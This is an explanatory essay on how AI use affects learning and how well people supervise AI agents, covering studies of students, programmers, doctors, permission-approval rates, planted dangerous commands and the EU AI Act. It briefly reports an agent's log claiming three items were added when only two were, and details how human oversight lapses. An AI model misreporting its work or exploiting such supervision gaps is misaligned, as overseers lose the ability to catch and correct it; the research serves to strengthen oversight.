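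These tests don't rely on people's honesty about how they used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which more than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. But someone has to supervise the test. In a pilot of the experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people asked to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

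### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known field experiment. It took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers. The rest practised without AI.

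During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When everyone then worked without AI, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users' advantage in practice did not carry over. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought GPT Base was helping.

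Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, this is good evidence that access to GPT Base made students do worse on their own. It is weaker evidence that they stopped thinking. Bastani and colleagues report that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch", which suggests that many did. But a student could read each of the chatbot's solutions attentively and still do badly in the exam, because she had had less practice at finding solutions herself.

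Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reports that the students who used AI were overly optimistic about their own learning. A questionnaire would probably have missed the loss that the exam revealed.

### Did the same thing happen outside experiments?

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. If students had simply become quicker or lazier, they should have sped up on both.

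Across 3.2 million learning interactions, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. It did not detectably change in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI. On a separate college placement test, students also got faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

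To study retention, the researchers used placement-test questions that the software had assigned at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% when students were supervised and rose by 85% when they weren't. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, they would get about 53% right with supervision and 74% without it, so a college that relied on the unsupervised test would think its students had improved.

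The supervised result rests on only 6,698 answers, so it is less certain than the size of the project suggests. The confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers also modelled the change as a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a gradual decline, and the published figures for that model imply a p-value of about 0.06.

The researchers also never observed anyone using AI. The study times and the retention scores come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't tell whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that they can identify no other explanation that predicts the whole pattern, including lower scores with supervision and higher scores without it.

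However, two separate causes could produce those opposite results. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will get higher scores on it, whatever they have learned. A decline in reading skills, for example, could lower supervised scores on word problems more than on graph problems. The opposite results are therefore strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence about why they do worse on supervised ones.

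Rismanchian and colleagues go too far when they describe the pattern as cognitive surrender across a whole population. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a method may understand it in three minutes instead of struggling with it for five, and the platform would record only that she took less time.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched how people used AI, then tested them. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could use written instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI help, which covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

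The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test than those without it. That is a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

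Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort the developers with AI into six patterns of use:

| What people did with the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
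| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked one or two questions, then gradually handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. So the overall result combines people who learned roughly as much as they would have without AI with people who learned far less.

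The people with the worst scores sent the assistant between 5 and 15 queries, so counting follow-up messages would have ranked them among the most engaged. Time spent was also a poor guide to quiz scores. Nine people who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than nine who pasted it in, but their scores were not notably different. The two people with the highest average score worked in almost the same way as those who had the assistant write everything, except that they then asked what the code did.

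Still, this does not show that asking for explanations will raise someone's score. People chose how to use the assistant, and Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link. Developers who already knew more about this type of programming may have found it easier to ask good questions, while those who were lost may have had to keep asking for fixes. Two people are also far too few to justify recommending a method.

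The assistant may also have reduced learning by preventing errors. The typical developer with AI encountered one error, compared with three for the typical developer without it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned about Trio by working through the errors. If so, even an attentive user would learn less when the assistant's code ran without errors.

Comments after the quiz give some direct evidence of inattention. Some developers with AI said they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. As a group, they also reported learning less than the others did, so they were at least partly aware of the problem. But they had a reason to let the assistant write everything, because the researchers paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and this was the fastest way. Participants did know that a quiz would follow.

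### Doctors who already had the skill

Students and developers learning a new library do not yet have the skill in question. But in 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors worked at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths in the bowel on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

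Before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The drop may not have been due to AI. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random to the earlier or later period, and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors were also busier, since the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the original rate without AI. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives some reason to suspect that something else had changed.

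If the system did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A change of habit is at least as plausible, because three months seems a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. The detection rate alone does not show how carefully the doctors were looking. To separate the two explanations, researchers could track doctors' eyes with the system switched off, or ask them to find growths in recorded colonoscopies after warning them that no marks will appear.

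### Was engagement the reason?

To show that people remember less because they were less engaged, researchers need to measure both engagement and memory in the same people. They also need to show that, among people with the same tool, those who were more engaged remembered more. They can then estimate how much of the tool's effect engagement accounts for:

part due to engagement = tool's effect on engagement × extra recall per unit of engagement

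Suppose AI users recall 12 percentage points less than others and rate their effort one point lower. If, among people using the same tool, each extra point of effort goes with 5 percentage points more recall, the difference in effort accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points. Either the other 7 have another cause, or effort ratings are a poor measure of engagement.

Bergh and colleagues measured effort and recall in the same 55 computer science students. Each student solved three introductory programming problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. They then answered ten open questions about the work without seeing their code, once immediately and again two days later.

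| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the submitted code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little between the two tests. The ChatGPT users therefore seem to have taken in less to begin with, instead of forgetting it faster. (Answering the same questions twice may have helped everyone remember.)

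As the problems got harder, students' ratings of their own effort rose less with ChatGPT than with web search. Changes in mental load, as measured by pupil size and heart rate, didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the researchers lost a lot of these data. So ChatGPT affected both reported effort and recall, as we would expect if lower effort caused the poorer recall. But these group averages don't show that the students who tried less were the ones who remembered less. Some questions were about details of the submitted solutions, and students who wrote more of the code themselves would have come across more of those details, however hard they were trying.

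Other research on effort and memory has produced mixed results. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a study in which school students who relied on AI-generated notes put in less effort and remembered less than those who made their own. Padmakumar and colleagues found no reliable link between how much developers offloaded and how well they understood their programs afterwards. Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity and recall in the same people, but their EEG data are hard to interpret.

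People can even learn more while putting in less effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people practised writing with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice but later wrote better cover letters unaided than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. Anyone who inferred effort from the quality of the letters would have wrongly concluded that the AI group had tried harder.

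Kewenig and colleagues tested 297 workers' recall of the topics they had written about three days earlier, and treated it as one component of engagement. This is reasonable for comparing two versions of a tool. But researchers who define engagement partly by recall can't use the same recall scores as evidence that engagement improves memory.

A strong link between engagement and memory in the same people would still leave some doubt about whether engagement improved memory, because able or interested students might both try harder and remember more. The best evidence would come from giving everyone the same AI tool, randomly assigning some people to engage more with its output, and checking that they did before testing what everyone remembers.

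### Why careful people fail and careless people pass

A contracts lawyer might compare every clause with the AI's summary, find nothing wrong, and be unable to say a week later which of her suppliers required 90 days' notice. She learned nothing new, because she had seen hundreds of such clauses, and she may not have tried to remember the figure. Choudhuri and colleagues mention research showing that people are less likely to remember information if they expect to find it online, and the lawyer knows she can look up the contract in the file.

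A trainee can also fail despite paying close attention. He might spend an hour on the liability clause, following every cross-reference, and still be unable to explain it because he doesn't know what "indirect loss" means. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 4 of the 26 developers without AI failed to finish the second task in time, though they were probably thinking about what they were doing.

People can also pass without having been engaged. Daniel might answer correctly without having opened the summary because he already knows that this supplier always asks for 90 days.

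Suppose that 50 of 100 employees check their summaries against the contract. A week later, 30 of those 50 can give the notice period, as can 5 of the 50 who didn't check. A right answer is then good evidence of checking, because 30 of the 35 right answers come from people who checked. But 20 of the 65 people who answer wrongly also checked, so a manager who assumed that everyone who failed had been careless would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

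Now suppose the employees handle so many contracts that only 20% of those who checked can remember any particular notice period. The wrong answers then come from 40 people who checked and 45 who didn't, so a wrong answer is almost no evidence of whether someone was careful.

### When should people test retention?

In education, what students can do afterwards usually matters most. A mathematics teacher wants students to be able to solve problems, so an unaided exam is the right test even if it can't show why someone failed it. The exam should include new problems, since students can memorise old answers, and at least part of it should come weeks later. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, so it measured what people had understood but not how long they would remember it.

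The work that students produce with AI is a poor substitute for testing what they can do afterwards. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but differ in skill, because one used AI to practise more effectively and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming site that doesn't enforce limits on AI and linked them to entrants in major supervised contests that ban it. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds selecting people who used AI to complement their practice.

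For professional skill, the right test depends on what people will have to do without the tool. A hospital whose system sometimes fails needs to know how well its doctors find growths unaided. A software company may not need developers to remember Trio's commands, but it does need people who can find errors in AI-written code, the task on which the developers with AI did worst. Perkins's advice to keep a field's ways of solving problems and justifying answers is a good guide to what the test should cover. Employers should also test the same people before they start using the tool, so they can tell whether someone lost a skill or never had it.

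For a one-off task, retention is usually the wrong measure. Ruth doesn't need to remember the notice period, because she can look it up. The measure should instead cover whether the page was right and whether someone checked it when it was worth checking. Daniel could pass the manager's test by reading the summary after he had sent it, without knowing whether it matched the contract.

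## Is a person who approves an AI agent's work still thinking critically?

Suppose the company now gives Ruth and Daniel an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with tools. It goes through 50 supplier contracts, enters each notice date in a register, and emails the suppliers the company wants to leave. It asks for permission before each action, about 200 times. Ruth and Daniel could both click "approve" every time, even though only Ruth was following what the agent did. Experiments and records of real use suggest that many people approve routine requests with little thought, but an approval rate can't show which people do this.

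### How supervising differs from judging one answer

An agent can be right nearly every time and still get most jobs wrong. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 actions is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Daniel would therefore see about 199 good requests for every bad one, but nearly two-thirds of his jobs would contain an error. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take him 100 minutes.

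Each request can also look fine on its own. If the agent opens an outdated version of a contract, it may still copy the notice date correctly, enter it in the right row and write a polite email. Ruth would have to remember which file it opened to notice that the email is wrong.

Often the supervisor doesn't see the work and has to reconstruct it from the agent's record. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket held only two of them.

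The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The groups were small, but these results fit Hallsworth's worry that people relax because a language model's fluent explanations make it seem to have an internal supervisor.

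If Ruth waited to review the finished register, the emails would already have gone out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to oversee agents while they run, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors and some actions cannot be undone.

### What automation research had already found

Psychologists studied similar problems in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. They call it "complacency" when a person poorly monitors an automated system, usually one that has seemed reliable.

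In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Participants had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. When the gauges were their only task, participants monitored them well. Complacency therefore depended on having other work to do, and people who use agents usually have other work.

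Rare targets are also harder to detect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". Other researchers found that a correction button helped less when the images were harder. An undo button might let Daniel reverse a hasty click, but it wouldn't help if he never recognised the error.

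Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on how people allocate attention. Both experts and novices showed them, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably removed them.

In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded 20 airline pilots' eye movements in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots often failed to check which mode the automation was in. At other times they looked at the mode display but didn't process it deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do.

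Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, objected to inferring complacency from a missed failure. Even an ideal supervisor sometimes has to look away from a reliable system, and will miss whatever happens then. He argued that researchers should first work out how often a supervisor ought to check, and call the supervisor complacent only for checking less often than that. A missed error doesn't by itself show complacency in someone supervising an AI agent either, but research on AI agents rarely sets such a standard.

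### Approving 97% of requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click reflexively, although it grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

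The approval rate doesn't show whether someone is thinking critically. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A person who studies every request and rejects those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, the same as a person who rejects 30 at random and stops only about one harmful action. The higher rejection rate for plans also doesn't prove that people think harder about them. Plans may give users more to disagree with, since there are many acceptable ways to organise a program and few reasons to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

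Anthropic also tested whether people would reject a clearly dangerous command. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with such a command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

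This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary work, because the testers were not risking their own code. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker rejected during the experiment, and a checker that blocked nearly everything would also catch 89% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the results, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with its own automated checker.

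Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Writing such a rule can be mindful. Ruth might let the agent read any contract but require it to ask before sending an email. She would then have fewer requests to review and more time for each. However, most of the users who had written rules had made them broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Someone who permits every Python program may think they have allowed only a few calculations, but a Python program can also delete files.

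### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic had published an earlier study of the same product in February. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

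These findings are compatible because approving and interrupting measure different things. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing the next request, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

They may well do so, but interruptions may also have increased for other reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as the company acknowledges. If their tasks are also longer, they have more time in each turn to interrupt the agent. If users interrupted at a constant rate per minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the share of turns with an interruption from 5% to 9%. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who gave up after ten.

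Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users were supplying corrections or missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. A user can notice that an agent is slow and stop it without understanding its work.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These stops help if they come at the right moments. But if Daniel checks the work only when the agent asks something, he will miss any mistake it makes with high confidence.

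### When people check and still miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what supervisors do by giving 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks because of a fault in two, and passed them despite a fault in the other two. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

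Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. They usually didn't fail for lack of activity:

| What happened | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| They examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| They produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| They recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" the code might not reveal this fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of this test, the participant had to consider how the program might be wrong.

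Participants' confidence ratings were little help in identifying failures, since they were 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault. Participants spent a smaller share of their time typing when they fixed the fault, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who treated typing as a sign of engagement could favour the wrong people. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, but some of that difference is presumably the time needed to make the repair.

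Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so lack of knowledge may explain some of the misses. How often people used agents made no detectable difference to the share they fixed, which is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's experienced users supervise agents better.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results. One said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, which a supervisor at work would seldom have reason to do.

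### Reviewing the plan

If nobody can think about 200 approvals, people might do better to think about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people online, using cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make users think before they can proceed. Participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. The other two were sound. The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions:

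| Condition | What people had to do before their final assessment | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step | 45 |
| What-if | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed | 50 |
| Both | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if questions | 59 |

Participants then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers used this feedback to measure overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between those two was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The assumptions question did not significantly increase overall mental load. Participants found the combination of questions most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

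Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective intervention, but in their simple comparisons it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with the "Proceed" button. A further analysis, which adjusted for individual differences and the task, appears to show that the question did harm, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45).

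The outcome in that analysis may be reversed. The analysis ranks the four conditions in exactly the opposite order from the raw accuracy figures, and it shows people doing better on the plans with errors when the raw figures show them doing worse. If the model predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback, both contradictions would disappear, and the assumptions question would have produced better results than the control. The researchers would need to confirm this, so for now the study doesn't establish whether asking the question is better than asking none.

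It is also unclear why the assumptions question did better than the what-if questions. GPT-4o wrote assumptions specific to each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a template. That specificity may have directed people to the errors, regardless of the kind of thinking the question encouraged.

Participants saw the draft before they answered the questions, so they were not approving a plan before the AI carried it out. The researchers also made every draft follow its plan. A real agent can depart from a good plan. For example, Ruth might approve "email the suppliers we are leaving", and the agent might then email the wrong supplier.

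### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

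These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July delayed them. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it is 2 August 2028. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but one that updates a register of supplier contracts probably would not.

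The part about automation bias is the hardest to test. Daniel could explain the bias and still approve 200 requests in a row, and Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions gives little reason to expect that a warning would prevent the bias. The power to stop the system is easier to verify, but if nobody has pressed the stop button, the system may have performed well or the supervisor may have been absent.

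Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against requiring this, saying it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has a stake in the question, but its test with the dangerous command supports the argument. The case for flexible rules is stronger if organisations have to show that their supervisors catch problems some other way.

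### How to test whether supervision is real

The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which would record what the agent did and when someone stopped it. To show that the oversight was real, an organisation would also need evidence that the supervisor stepped in at the right times, noticed faults and understood the work.

Counting interventions is not enough to judge a supervisor, because needless ones can break work that was going well. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI systems as supervisors, penalizes both interrupting an agent that was going to succeed and letting an agent make a mistake. The supervisor sees each irreversible action before the agent takes it and can replace only one action per run.

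Researchers could score people in a similar way by rerunning jobs without the intervention to see how they would have ended. Suppose that 20 of 100 jobs would have failed, and that Ruth and Daniel each interrupt 18:

| | Interrupted a job that would have failed | Interrupted a job that would have succeeded | Missed a job that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Daniel | 4 | 14 | 16 |

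Ruth and Daniel interrupt the agent at the same rate, but Daniel's interruptions are hardly better placed than if he had picked jobs at random. An agent may act differently each time, so researchers would need to rerun each job several times. They should also check whether the intervention solved the problem, because Ruth might stop the right email and then send a worse one.

An employer can test what supervisors miss by planting faults in the agent's work, provided that the faults can do no damage. The test should also include correct actions that look odd, to identify supervisors who reject anything unfamiliar. The faults need to be rare, because frequent ones would remove the long error-free stretches that make supervision difficult. Each supervisor will therefore see too few faults for a reliable individual score, so the employer would do better to estimate the share of faults that a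 whole team catches.

Supervisors should also be able to say what the agent did. In the 1980s Mica Endsley developed a test like this for pilots, in which researchers freeze a flight simulator at unexpected moments, blank the displays and ask the pilots what is happening. An employer could pause the contract agent and ask Daniel which suppliers it has written to, which version of each contract it used, and what it has left undone. He shouldn't have to recite all 200 actions, but he should know about the ones he can't reverse. Some questions should cover facts missing from the agent's summary. Otherwise he could answer them all by reading the summary and still not know that an email went to the wrong company.

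## What makes users more mindful, and do the measures register it?

Daniel's employer could also change the software so that he has to think before he sends a summary. For instance, the assistant could withhold the summary until he types the notice period he expects to find. A change like this also tests the measures. If it makes Daniel think more, good measures of engagement should all shift. If one doesn't, either it is insensitive or the change didn't work, and researchers need several measures to tell which.

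### Deciding first, waiting or asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried cognitive forcing functions with AI advice. These are interventions that interrupt snap judgements, such as the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that doctors were already using. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

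The experiment had three forcing functions:

- people chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. A final group had no AI.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing functions |
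|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's whole suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: made the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Difficulty, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The forcing functions made people less likely to remove the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. The fall from 30% to 26% in how often they followed the AI's whole suggestion could be due to chance. Two measures of overreliance taken from the same answers therefore gave different results on whether the forcing functions had worked.

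Accuracy across all questions didn't improve either, possibly because the forcing functions also led people to reject some good advice. When the AI was right, the share of people who removed the right ingredient seems to have fallen from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, and the difference could be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether forcing functions made people think harder. People rated the task as no more difficult with them than without. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds can think about something else, and someone who never clicks the button can't follow a wrong suggestion, whether or not they would have examined it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show which of them, if any, made people scrutinise the advice.

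On average, trust was only slightly lower with forcing functions (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5), and so was the wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78). Neither difference was significant, although the experiment is well known for showing that people dislike the designs that help them. People did find the versions with forcing functions significantly more complex, and those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

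Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing functions mostly help people who already enjoy thinking. They split participants at the median score on four questions about need for cognition. Among high scorers, the share who removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested fell from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other don't show that the groups differ. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

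Those figures also show that high scorers followed the AI's mistakes more often than low scorers did. This doesn't mean high scorers thought less, because low scorers more often removed some other wrong ingredient, which didn't count as overreliance.

### Why explanations often failed

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely make the effort designers had hoped for, which was to read the AI's explanation of each answer and reject the answer when they noticed faulty reasoning. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

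An explanation may also have nothing to do with the error. In the meal experiment, the explanation gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour for each replacement. Those figures could look sensible even when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to replace. To catch the mistake, people had to compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. Similarly, if the assistant explained at length why suppliers often ask for 60 days' notice, Daniel still wouldn't know whether this supplier did, but he could check if it gave him a link to the clause.

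In a 2025 study of 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The last result complicates the account from Buçinca and colleagues. Contradictions would make no difference if people treated explanations only as a sign of competence, so at least some people must have read them.

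In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk for Microsoft, Vorvoreanu (2024) pointed out that citations make an answer look like a research paper, which may discourage people from checking it. She also criticised the standard notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect. People seem to have learned this already, but the notice doesn't mention that an answer may be incomplete, so Daniel could read it every day without wondering whether the summary had left out a renewal clause.

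### Critiques beside the output

A tool can criticise an answer instead of explaining it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested "provocations", one- or two-sentence critiques of an AI's suggestions. They borrowed the idea partly from Salomon, who had found lasting improvements in students' reading comprehension when a computer interrupted them with questions about the text.

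Twenty-four people used an AI tool to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The tool suggested factors for ranking the options, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a provocation under each factor, such as a note that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

| | With provocations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
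| Similarity of film shortlists, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions in the tool | 155 | 152 |
| General reflection questionnaire | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Questionnaire on reflection while using AI | 3.68 | 3.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and people who had seen provocations scored worse on both questionnaires. On one individual question, they were significantly less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.08 against 4.08). Drosos and colleagues suspect that people relied on the provocations instead of doubting the AI themselves. The difference may also be a fluke, since the two questionnaires had 30 questions in total and chance alone would make one or two look significant.

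The evidence that provocations worked comes from what people said while using the tool. One participant had treated box-office takings as important, became confused by a provocation about them, and then gave them less weight. Drosos and colleagues call this "productive confusion" and doubt that people would remember it when filling in a questionnaire. A record of clicks would hardly show it either.

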